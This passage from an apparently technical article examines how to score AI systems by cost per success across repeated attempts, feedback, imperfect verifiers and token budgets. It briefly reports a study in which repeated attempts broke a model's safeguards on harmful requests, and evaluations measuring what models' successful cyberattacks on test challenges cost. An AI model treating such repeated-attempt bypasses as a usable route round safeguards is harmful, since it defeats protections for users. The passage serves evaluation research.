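| $5 | $2.57 | $2.70 | $2.65 | $2.57 | 2 |
| $8 | $4.36 | $4.68 | $4.71 | $4.67 | 3 |
| $12 | $6.75 | $7.32 | $7.45 | $7.47 | 4 |

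Relying on the average cost per success can lead a user to make too many attempts or too few. If a success is worth $2, four attempts are profitable, because the average cost is only $1.32. But they earn 31 cents less per task than a single attempt, because each added success costs at least $3.02. A user who wants the lowest average cost would always choose one attempt, and would give up 72 cents per task if a success were worth $12.

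Averaging costs over several attempts can also hide an expensive one. A user who values each success at $5 should stop after two attempts, because the second adds successes at $3.02 each, while the third and fourth cost far more than $5 per added success. Going from one attempt to four still looks just acceptable when the extra attempts are combined, at about $4.97 per added success.

Some evaluators already use a version of the marginal rule. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes the common practice of reporting a score at the point where it levels off or its slope falls below some limit. If the score is the number of tasks solved, plotted against spending, the slope is the extra successes per dollar, which is 1 divided by the marginal cost.

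### Why pass@k keeps rising slowly

Researchers have tested far more than four attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem on tests of math and programming. The small model Pythia-160M solved 0.27 percent of math problems with one attempt and 57 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250.

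Brown and colleagues found that, for most models and tasks, the curve was close to

pass@k = exp(−a × k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is high, this means that the unsolved share is roughly a × k^(−b). Such a relationship is called a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. The fit was less exact than for the familiar laws relating a model's performance to its training, and a few curves didn't follow it closely.

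The pattern was puzzling because it doesn't hold for any single task. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails is 37 percent after 100 attempts but only 0.004 percent after 1,000. This decline is exponential, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the slow decline for a whole benchmark comes from the mix of tasks.

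After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mainly those with success probabilities of around 1/k or less. How quickly the unsolved share falls therefore depends on how many tasks have very low success probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law requires this density near p = 0. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1).

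They checked the explanation on 128 math problems and on 159 harmful requests used to test whether attackers can bypass a model's safeguards. On each problem or request, failures declined exponentially, while the averages for most models followed a power law. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception because its safeguards failed on every request within the attempts allowed. It had no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the average, so its curve rose faster than a power law. A general condition for this faster pattern, given in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), is that tasks with success probabilities near zero are extremely rare.

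Under the power law, the cost of an extra success grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made. If the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b), the next attempt solves a fraction of about b/k of the remaining tasks, so at a cost of c per attempt, an extra success costs about ck/b. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimated b at 0.34 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the HumanEval programming exercises. At that value, an extra success takes about 29 more attempts after the first 10 and about 290 more after the first 100. Halving the number of unsolved exercises takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

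A power law implies that the system will eventually solve every task, which may be false. Brown and colleagues found that none of the Pythia models solved any problem from the CodeContests programming benchmark in 10,000 attempts. If a system cannot solve some tasks, its pass@k levels off below 100 percent, and the marginal cost of a success grows without limit as the solvable tasks run out.

### Switching to another system

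A high marginal cost is a reason to stop only if the user has no cheaper way to get a success. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 prices. Five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6 percent of the 300 issues for $10.80. One attempt solved 24.0 percent for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7 percent for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Going from one DeepSeek attempt to five cost about 21 cents per extra success, while a success on GPT-4o's first attempt cost 54 cents. DeepSeek's retries were therefore still worth buying, even though each extra success cost almost five times as much as a success on DeepSeek's first attempt.

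The 54 cents also understates what each success would cost with GPT-4o as a replacement, because it includes easy issues that DeepSeek would already have solved. In *RetryRoute*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a second system takes over after a failure. They tested image-editing models on requests such as changing the text on a sign, with other models judging the results. Across 50 combinations of model, test set and judge, an attempt made after a failure succeeded only 17 to 53 percent as often as a first attempt. The second OpenHands attempt is within this range, at about 27 percent.

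On one set of English requests, a fast model, FLUX.2 [klein], succeeded on only 14 percent of its second attempts. A slower model solved 44 percent of the requests that FLUX.2 had just failed, compared with 73 percent of all requests. FLUX.2's failures therefore reflected both its own weaknesses and requests that were hard for both models. A second FLUX.2 attempt used 110 seconds of computing time per success, and switching to the slower model used 114 seconds. A third FLUX.2 attempt used twice as much computing time per success as the second.

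Weitzman's rule for choosing which system to try first assumes that one system's failure gives no information about the others. Cui and colleagues show that when requests that are hard for one system tend to be hard for others, no fixed ranking of the systems is best in general. Their method estimates each model's chance of success from the failures so far, then plans whether to retry, switch or give up. With an average of 50 seconds of computing time per request, it solved 88.8 percent of the English requests. Repeatedly trying one model solved 81.7 percent. The same planning method using only first-attempt success rates solved 85.4 percent, though it did slightly better than the full method in two of the eight test groups.

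Retries can also delay other users' requests. In a simulation by Cui and colleagues, a plan that allowed six fast attempts before switching delivered 82.7 percent of edits on time when requests were rare. When requests arrived three times as often, the retries created long queues and only 9.3 percent arrived on time. At that higher rate, switching after the first failure delivered 74.2 percent on time.

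### Switching to another task

A user with many tasks and a limited budget can also leave a failed task and try a new one. Meir and colleagues measure success here by coverage@cost, the average number of different tasks solved for a given total number of attempts. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, attempts every task once, removes the solved ones, and only then retries the failures.

This order is optimal when all tasks are equally valuable and the system can't tell in advance which are hard. On average, the system is less likely to succeed at a task it has already failed than at one it hasn't tried. With the easy and hard tasks from the first example and an unlimited supply of new ones, each success costs an average of 2c if the system never retries, 2.54c if it can make up to two attempts per task, and 5.56c if it works on each task until it succeeds. Huang calculates the same averages,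 and Meir and colleagues prove that they never fall as the cap on attempts rises, whatever the spread of difficulty.

The lowest average cost is the right guide when new tasks are plentiful, because money spent on a retry could have paid for a first attempt at another task. When the number of tasks is fixed, the marginal cost is the right guide. A maintenance team with thousands of similar bugs might try each one once before retrying any, while a company with one critical bug has no other task to switch to.

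Meir and colleagues compared their method, Reset-and-Discard, with working on each task until it is solved. After 1,319 attempts on a set of 1,319 school math problems, Reset-and-Discard had solved 81 percent of the problems and the alternative had solved 34 percent. This baseline is easy to beat because a single very hard problem can use up much of the budget, and a small cap on attempts per task would avoid most of that waste. If the budget is large enough to finish every task, the order of attempts no longer matters and both methods solve the same number.

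### What the cost measures divide

Several other measures combine cost with success, and they can give very different figures for the same system. The table applies them to the example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, at $1 per attempt.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-pass | Cost of an attempt divided by the success probability, for each task, then averaged | $5.56 |
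| Expected cost per success | Cost of all runs divided by the number of successes | $2.00 with one run per task |
| Marginal cost of a success | Extra spending divided by extra successes | $5.56 for the second attempt |
| Coverage@cost | Different tasks solved for a given total number of attempts | 50 per 100 attempts if new tasks are plentiful |
| Log failure likelihood per dollar | −ln(1 − p) divided by the cost of an attempt, for one task | 2.30 for easy tasks, 0.11 for hard ones |

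*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines its measure for one problem at a time. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a correct answer costs c/p on average. Averaging this over the easy and hard tasks gives $5.56, the average cost per task of solving every task with no cap on attempts. Dividing total spending by total successes after one attempt per task gives only $2, because most of those successes come from easy tasks. The first figure is relevant to a user who needs every task solved, and the second to one who will accept whatever the first attempts produce.

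If a model can never solve one of the problems, its average cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by including a human expert as an alternative and using either the model or the expert for each problem, whichever is cheaper. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average cost was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was much cheaper to run but solved few of the problems, so the expert's fee probably made up almost all of the $15.33.

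They also tested majority voting, in which a model answers the same question three or four times and the most common answer is used. It didn't reduce the cost of a correct answer on any of six datasets. Three votes cost three times as much as one answer, so they would have to triple the chance of a correct answer to break even.

The cost of an attempt should include the cost of checking it. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) adds the cost of a human reviewer's time to the price of each edited image. In its test of 100 marketing and design edits, a successful image cost between $0.66 and $1.42. Models with low prices per image were more expensive overall because they failed more often and each failure took up a reviewer's time.

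In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed measuring expected cost per success in tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular, which runs such tests, argues that a low success rate can make a model look harmless even when each success costs little. On one challenge that required exploiting a misused encryption method, a leading model succeeded in 1.7 percent of runs at an average of $3.81 per run. Dividing $3.81 by 0.017 gives $224 per success. On a harder challenge, a success rate of 4.16 percent and an average cost of $40.18 per run gave $965 per success.

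The cost per success has to include failed runs. Successful runs on the first challenge cost $2.87 each because the model stopped once it succeeded, while failed runs usually continued to the step limit. Reporting only the $2.87 would understate the cost of a success by a factor of almost 80. A higher step limit makes failures more expensive but may turn some of them into successes. UK AISI therefore recommends calculating the cost per success at several budget levels, which reduces the risk of overestimating it.

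For a single challenge with a fixed success probability, each new run has the same expected cost per success, so the average and marginal costs are equal. The retry tax appears only when an evaluator combines challenges of different difficulty. The estimated cost per success can still be very uncertain. If a rate of 1.7 percent came from one success in 60 runs, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about $43 to $9,000 per success. When no run succeeds, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before stopping, because a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence than one after $2.

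Comparing two models by their average cost per success can penalise the more capable one. Suppose one model solves ten challenges for $1 each, and another solves the same ten for $1 each and an eleventh for $50. The second model matches the first on the ten shared challenges and solves one more, but its average is $5.45. An increase in the average is therefore hard to interpret without the cost of each challenge. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average was similar to or slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. The model could have cost more for the same successes, or it could have solved a different set of challenges. The comparison is easier when a model solves more challenges and its average cost falls. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of the multi-stage challenges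 than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success.

The last measure in the table suits a user who has a fixed budget for one task and wants the best chance of solving it. A budget of B dollars pays for B/c attempts, and the chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(B/c) = exp(−B × [−ln(1 − p)/c]).

The chance of failure falls as the quantity in square brackets rises. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, call this quantity the negative log failure likelihood per dollar. They prove that if the budget is large compared with the cost of an attempt, the user should spend it all on the system for which this quantity is highest.

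When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so this measure ranks systems in the same order as cost-of-pass. The two rankings can differ for more reliable systems. Suppose system A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while system B costs 50 cents and succeeds half the time. B has the lower cost per success, at $1.00 compared with $1.11. But with $3 to spend, three attempts by A all fail 0.1 percent of the time, while six attempts by B all fail 1.6 percent of the time. B is the better choice for a user who can retry for as long as necessary and keeps any unspent money, while A is better for one who has set aside $3 and cares only about solving the task.

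Dong and Shigida used the measure to decide how long each attempt should be. On 216 programming contest problems, with a limit of $2 per problem, they compared many short, independent answers from a model with one long run by an agent that used the same model and could test its code. The short answers solved more problems at every level of spending. On one problem they studied closely, the agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of model calls, because each call processed a longer history. The result comes from one agent program and self-contained puzzles, and may not apply to software projects in which an agent has to explore many files before writing anything useful.

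## Feedback between attempts and errors in checking answers

Most of the calculations so far assume that attempts are independent and the verifier is reliable. Both assumptions often fail in everyday use. A programmer whose agent fails usually explains what went wrong before the agent tries again, and this feedback can make later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Verifiers also make errors, such as when a program passes its tests but still contains serious bugs, so some recorded successes are false.

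### Attempts with feedback

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterpart to pass@k for attempts made one after another. Seq@K is the probability that a model solves a task within K attempts, averaged over tasks, when the prompt for each new attempt includes the earlier answers and feedback on them. The sequence ends at the first success. If h₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds after one failure, and so on, then for one task

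Seq@K = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_K).

If feedback makes no difference, every h equals p and the formula becomes the one for pass@k.

The score depends on what the feedback contains, so Yen and colleagues compare three modes. Binary feedback indicates only that the attempt failed. Raw verifier feedback is the verifier's own output, such as the failed tests or a verdict on each item of a grading rubric. Critic feedback is a language model's comments on the failed answer, written with or without access to the rubric.

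The study covers 16 models and seven benchmarks, mostly with five attempts per task. Two benchmarks test programming, and the others test instruction following, reasoning from supplied material, medical conversations and research reports. The samples are small, typically 30 tasks, or 40 to 45 for programming. The table shows how raw verifier feedback changed the gap between the best and worst models.

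| Benchmark | Models | Gap in pass@5 (points) | Gap in Seq@5 (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (instruction following) | 7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | −43.3 to −3.3 |
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 4 | 18.5 | 31.1 | −7.4 to +29.6 |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 4 | 10.8 | 51.7 | +12.5 to +52.5 |

On AdvancedIF, all seven models scored between 93 and 100 percent with feedback, so their scores could differ little. On HumanEval Pro, the four models performed similarly without feedback but differed greatly in how well they used it.

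| Model | Pass@5 (%) | Seq@5, binary feedback (%) | Seq@5, failed tests shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest pass@5 but came second when given the failed tests. Sonnet improved a lot when told only that its code had failed. Across the two programming benchmarks, 48 percent of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were exact copies of the previous attempt.

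These gains come partly from skill at revision and partly from feedback that reveals some of what the verifier checks. On the programming tasks, the feedback showed up to two failed tests, usually with the expected output. If a task's tests call a function that the prompt never names, feedback supplies a missing instruction. Yen and colleagues excluded 15 of 100 programming tasks for this defect, and they note that other defects may remain.

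Yen and colleagues tested the effect of this information on CLBench DKR, a benchmark of reasoning in specialised fields. They counted the requirements that a model's first answer failed and checked how many its best later answer met. Independent new attempts repaired 36.5 percent of these failures and binary feedback repaired 34.4 percent. Comments from a critic without the rubric repaired 36.8 percent, so seeing an earlier answer and a general critique of it was no better than starting afresh. When the critic had seen the rubric, the figure was 73.8 percent.

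Pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68 across 26 model-benchmark combinations, none in programming. Part of this agreement comes from differences between benchmarks, since every model scored much higher on AdvancedIF than on the rest. The gains from attempts two to five on the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.08, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.31. How much a model gained from independent retries therefore poorly predicted how much it gained from feedback, although independent retries produced no gain in 11 of the 26 cases.

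The choice of metric can make a large difference to someone selecting a model. Yen and colleagues simulated a user who tests four models on ten programming tasks, picks the best, and then uses it with feedback on new tasks. On HumanEval Pro, models chosen by pass@5 had an average success rate of 70.8 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for models chosen by Seq@3. On MBPP Pro, the figures were 90.2 and 98.4 percent. Testing with Seq@3 also cost slightly less on average on both benchmarks, because feedback often produced a success sooner.

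### When to quit if feedback helps

When attempts are independent, a failure can only lower the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds. If the system receives feedback between attempts, a failure is still evidence that the task is hard, but it may also provide the information needed to solve the task.

Suppose a searcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a task is impossible. If the task is possible, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and each later one, helped by feedback, with probability 0.6. After one failure, the chance that the task is possible falls from 50 to 44 percent, but the chance that the next attempt succeeds rises from 10 to 27 percent. The chance of success on the next attempt then drops to 15 percent after two failures and 7 percent after three. If a success is worth eight times the cost of an attempt, making only one attempt loses value on average,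 but a plan of up to three attempts gains value.

Real results can follow the same pattern. The table combines results from five models that each tried 30 CLBench DKR tasks, with feedback from critics that had seen the rubric.

| Attempt | Tasks tried | Tasks solved | Success rate (%) | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 5 | 3.3 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 145 | 18 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 127 | 15 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
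| 4 | 112 | 15 | 13.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 97 | 2 | 2.1 | 48.5 |

If attempts were independent, the success rate should fall each round, because the easy tasks drop out first. Here it almost quadrupled after the first failure. Suppose each attempt costs c and a success is worth 20c. The first attempt is worth only 0.67c on average, so a searcher who looks one step ahead would never begin. But allowing four attempts produces 53 successes, worth 1,060c, at a total cost of 534c. In practice, each attempt would cost somewhat more than the last, because the prompt grows longer.

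Quitting after one or two failures can therefore be a mistake even if the agent's estimate of p is correct. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the 30 tasks on its first attempt and half of them within five. The fifth attempt added very little for any of the five models, so feedback delays the point at which an agent should quit but doesn't remove it.

Revisions can also undo earlier progress. One CLBench DKR task asked models to review a podcast package under 18 requirements. GPT-5.2's first four reviews failed four, three, two and one of the requirements, respectively. Its fifth and final review met the remaining requirement by proposing new wording for sensitive passages, but this broke another requirement, not to rewrite seriously unethical content, so the model never passed.

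### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Now suppose attempts are independent again but the verifier makes mistakes. Let t be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt produces a correct, accepted answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer, right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).

If the system stops at the first accepted answer, attempt j delivers a correct one with probability (1 − s)^(j − 1) × a, because the verifier must have rejected all the earlier answers. Adding this up over K attempts gives the probability of ending with a correct answer:

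(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^K).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds when a system makes all K attempts and picks one of the accepted answers at random. The result can't exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, however large K is.

For a single task, the share of accepted answers that are correct is the same on every attempt. Over a set of tasks, it usually falls on later attempts, because the tasks that reach them are those where correct answers are rare. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.8 chance of a correct answer on each attempt, half are impossible, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10 percent of wrong ones.

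| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted (% of tasks) | Wrong answer accepted (% of tasks) | Nothing accepted (% of tasks) | Correct share of accepted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 87 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 10.7 | 42.1 | 82 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 14.8 | 36.7 | 77 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 69 |
| 10 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 59 |
| No limit | 48.8 | 51.2 | 0 | 49 |

An evaluator who trusted this verifier would report a pass@1 of 46 percent when the true figure is 40 percent, and a pass@10 of 83 percent when the true figure is 50 percent. A small error in the verifier therefore inflates the score by 6 percentage points with one attempt and by 33 with ten.

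The chance that an accepted answer is correct also depends on which attempt produced it. In this example, it is 87 percent for the first attempt, 61 percent for the second, 24 percent for the third and 6 percent for the fourth.

### The best number of attempts when mistakes are costly

A wrong answer that passes the check can do more harm than no answer, for example if a company installs a faulty program. Let V be the value of a correct answer and L the loss from accepting a wrong one. Even if attempts are free, another one is worth allowing only if V times the increase in the chance of accepting a correct answer is greater than L times the increase in the chance of accepting a wrong one.

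In the example, the second attempt adds correct answers on 7.2 percent of tasks and wrong answers on 4.7 percent. The third adds correct answers on 1.3 percent and wrong ones on 4.1 percent. The best limit is two attempts if L equals V and three if L is a fifth of V. If L is more than 6.7 times V, even the first attempt loses more than it gains on average. The best limit is finite whenever L is above zero, because each further attempt adds 82 percent fewer correct answers than the one before but only about 10 percent fewer wrong ones.

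Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument early, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and tested it on HumanEval. They generated 200 answers per exercise with each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then checked the accepted answers with HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong acceptance was four times the value of a correct answer, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models in the main comparison, even if running the model cost nothing. For some model families, such as Code Llama, wrong acceptances increased slowly, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small.

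Stroebl and colleagues also built a mathematical model using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58 percent of exercises are easy, with a 0.87 probability of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a probability of 0.13. The verifier accepts a quarter of wrong answers. The best number of attempts is three or fewer when the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is between 0.7 and 2 times the value of a success.

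The number of worthwhile attempts is not always finite, however. In this model, each attempt at a hard exercise has a 13 percent chance of producing a correct answer and a 22 percent chance of producing a wrong one that passes the check. If the loss from accepting a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the value of a success, every further free attempt is worth making. The earlier example had a finite limit for any loss because half the tasks were impossible.

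Stroebl and colleagues also concluded that retries may never make a weak model as accurate as a strong one. They found that weaker models' accepted answers were more often wrong. If 80 percent of a weak model's accepted answers are correct, no number of attempts can raise its accuracy above 80 percent.

Iyengar's figures for the same tests seem to show the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5 percent of wrong answers from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, because Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong answers that were accepted, while the earlier finding is about the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent. With these acceptance rates, 12 percent of the weak model's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong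 one's. An evaluator can't assume that a verifier's error rate for one model applies to another.

### How reliable verifiers are now

Recent audits show that tests for realistic programming tasks still give many wrong results. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added stronger tests to about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent of the previously passing patches (proposed code changes) from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, dropping it to fifth place.

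The company Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, with its own benchmark, DeepSWE, which is unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the SWE-bench Pro tests accepted 8.5 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 24 percent of correct ones. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 0.3 percent and 1.1 percent. Datacurve has an interest in the result. It also used a language model to decide which solutions were correct, so the figures themselves contain some error.

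The SWE-bench Pro rates are close to those in the worked example. If we used them there instead, the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall from 86 percent with one attempt to 61 percent with ten. With the DeepSWE rates, it would fall only from 99.5 to 97 percent.

These calculations assume that the verifier is equally likely to accept a wrong answer on every task. Suppose instead that 10 percent of tasks have useless tests that accept anything, and the other 90 percent have perfect tests. The average error rate is still 10 percent, but the correct share in the example now rises from 87 percent with one attempt to 89 percent with ten. Retries can't produce wrong acceptances on tasks with perfect tests, and the useless tests accept the first answer. Real tests probably fall between these two cases. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, Iyengar found that the public tests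 accepted no wrong answers on most tasks but a large share of them on a few.

Other evidence also suggests that errors are concentrated in particular tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that the most common fault was lenient tests. One task required a website to let invited users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken because their tests are too lenient or too strict, or their prompts are incomplete or misleading.

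Extra attempts can make up for a verifier that rejects correct answers at random, though they increase spending. They help much less when a test requires a particular implementation that is not in the prompt, because the verifier will reject correct answers that use any other. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Repeated failure on those flawed tasks is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve them.

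Where no tests exist, developers often use language models as judges. In Iyengar's analysis of data from eight judges, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93 percent of correct answers to the MATH-500 problems but also 51 percent of wrong ones. Asking nine times and taking the majority verdict raised these figures to 95 and 53 percent. The judges often made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts worked better than one and reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter.

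### Generating, selecting and stopping

A system that makes repeated attempts has to generate a correct answer, select it from the others and stop at the right time. Pass@k with a perfect verifier measures only the first ability.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be very large. Iyengar examined 10,000 answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct to each of 128 math problems. The model answered 98 percent of the problems correctly at least once, but a majority vote, which selects the most common answer, was right on only about 43 percent. A majority vote will not select a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

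The best selection method depends on the task. Weaver, which combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers, chose a correct answer on 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 percent for judges that accept or reject each answer. On GPQA, Weaver was correct on 43 percent of problems, while selecting by a single judge's verdict was correct on 46 to 49 percent.

A system can also be good at selecting answers but bad at deciding when to stop. In the worked example with up to ten attempts, half the tasks are solvable, and the system submits a correct answer on 48.8 percent of all tasks, close to the 50 percent maximum. But it averages 6.5 attempts on each impossible task, compared with 1.2 on each solvable one. About 84 percent of its attempts go to tasks it can't solve, and it accepts a wrong answer on 65 percent of those tasks.

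How strict the verifier should be depends on how many attempts remain. In Iyengar's study of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a language model scored each patch between 0 and 1. With a single attempt, submitting every patch solved 32.5 percent of the tasks, while submitting only those that scored at least 0.5 solved 25.1 percent, because the filter discarded correct patches and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold was worthwhile.

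Coding agents often have to judge their work with tests they write themselves. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests separate correct patches from wrong ones, using 82,579 patches that various agents wrote for 619 tasks.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected (%) | Correct patches accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 |
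| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at catching wrong patches but rejected half of the correct ones. On only 9.2 percent of tasks, the highest share for any model, its tests reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. This standard is hard to meet because each task had about 133 patches on average, and Lu and colleagues had removed tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce.

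One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests was for a bug in Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. The test accepted a wrong patch because it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do. It also rejected a correct patch because it required an error message when the list was empty, though neither the bug report nor the official tests call for one.

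An agent that relies on tests like these may stop with a faulty patch or carry on after it has succeeded. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rates applied independently to every attempt at a task with p = 0.8, an agent that continued until its own tests passed would need 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 1.25 with a perfect verifier.

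## How the assumed budget changes the score

Evaluators also decide how much work a system may do before they record a failure. If the limit on tokens, time or money is too low for a task, they record a failure even when the system would have succeeded with a higher limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measures how much this affects the scores of advanced models.

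They tested three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple agent software on five benchmarks. Each model ran every task five times under each of two conditions, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, so the run could continue past the limit on how much text the model can read at once.

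A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In the first condition, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In the second, it also reported whether the answer was correct, and it ended the run at the first correct one. In both conditions, the software ended a run if another model classified three or more submissions in a row as the same answer.

The study also reuses runs from two of the institute's cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. These runs had caps of 50 and 100 million tokens, and the models always learned whether they had succeeded.

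### Where a larger budget helps

At each point in a run, McFadyen and colleagues counted the best score reached so far. One set of runs therefore shows what the score would have been under any lower cap, provided the agent would have worked the same way. The table compares the usual limit in published evaluations with the cap in the study. The gains are averages over the six models and both conditions, and the last column shows each gain spread evenly over the increase in budget.

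| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
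| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, by about 11 points either way on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample also has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about 1.4 more problems.

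TerminalBench's gain looks small only because the study's cap is barely higher than the longest usual limit. Relative to the increase in budget, its gain is almost as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro also depends on the starting point. Its published limits range from 50 to 250 turns, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens, and the table starts from the upper end. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. An evaluator who used a limit near the lower end would therefore have missed much more than 0.3 points. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual limit.

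Readers often can't tell which limit a published score assumes. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks and the cyber tests. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 57 gave no cost limit and 28 did not state how many submissions the model could make.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. They solved more tasks in at least two runs on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, which excluded The Last Ones. They also solved those tasks more consistently on five of the six, but used fewer tokens on only four. A low token cap can therefore hide progress between model generations.

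Tillman (2026) suggests a reason in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably improved with longer work only up to the lengths they had practised in training. Some recent models keep improving far beyond those lengths, though perhaps only in certain fields. Outsiders can rarely test this explanation because developers seldom publish how much computing each training task used.

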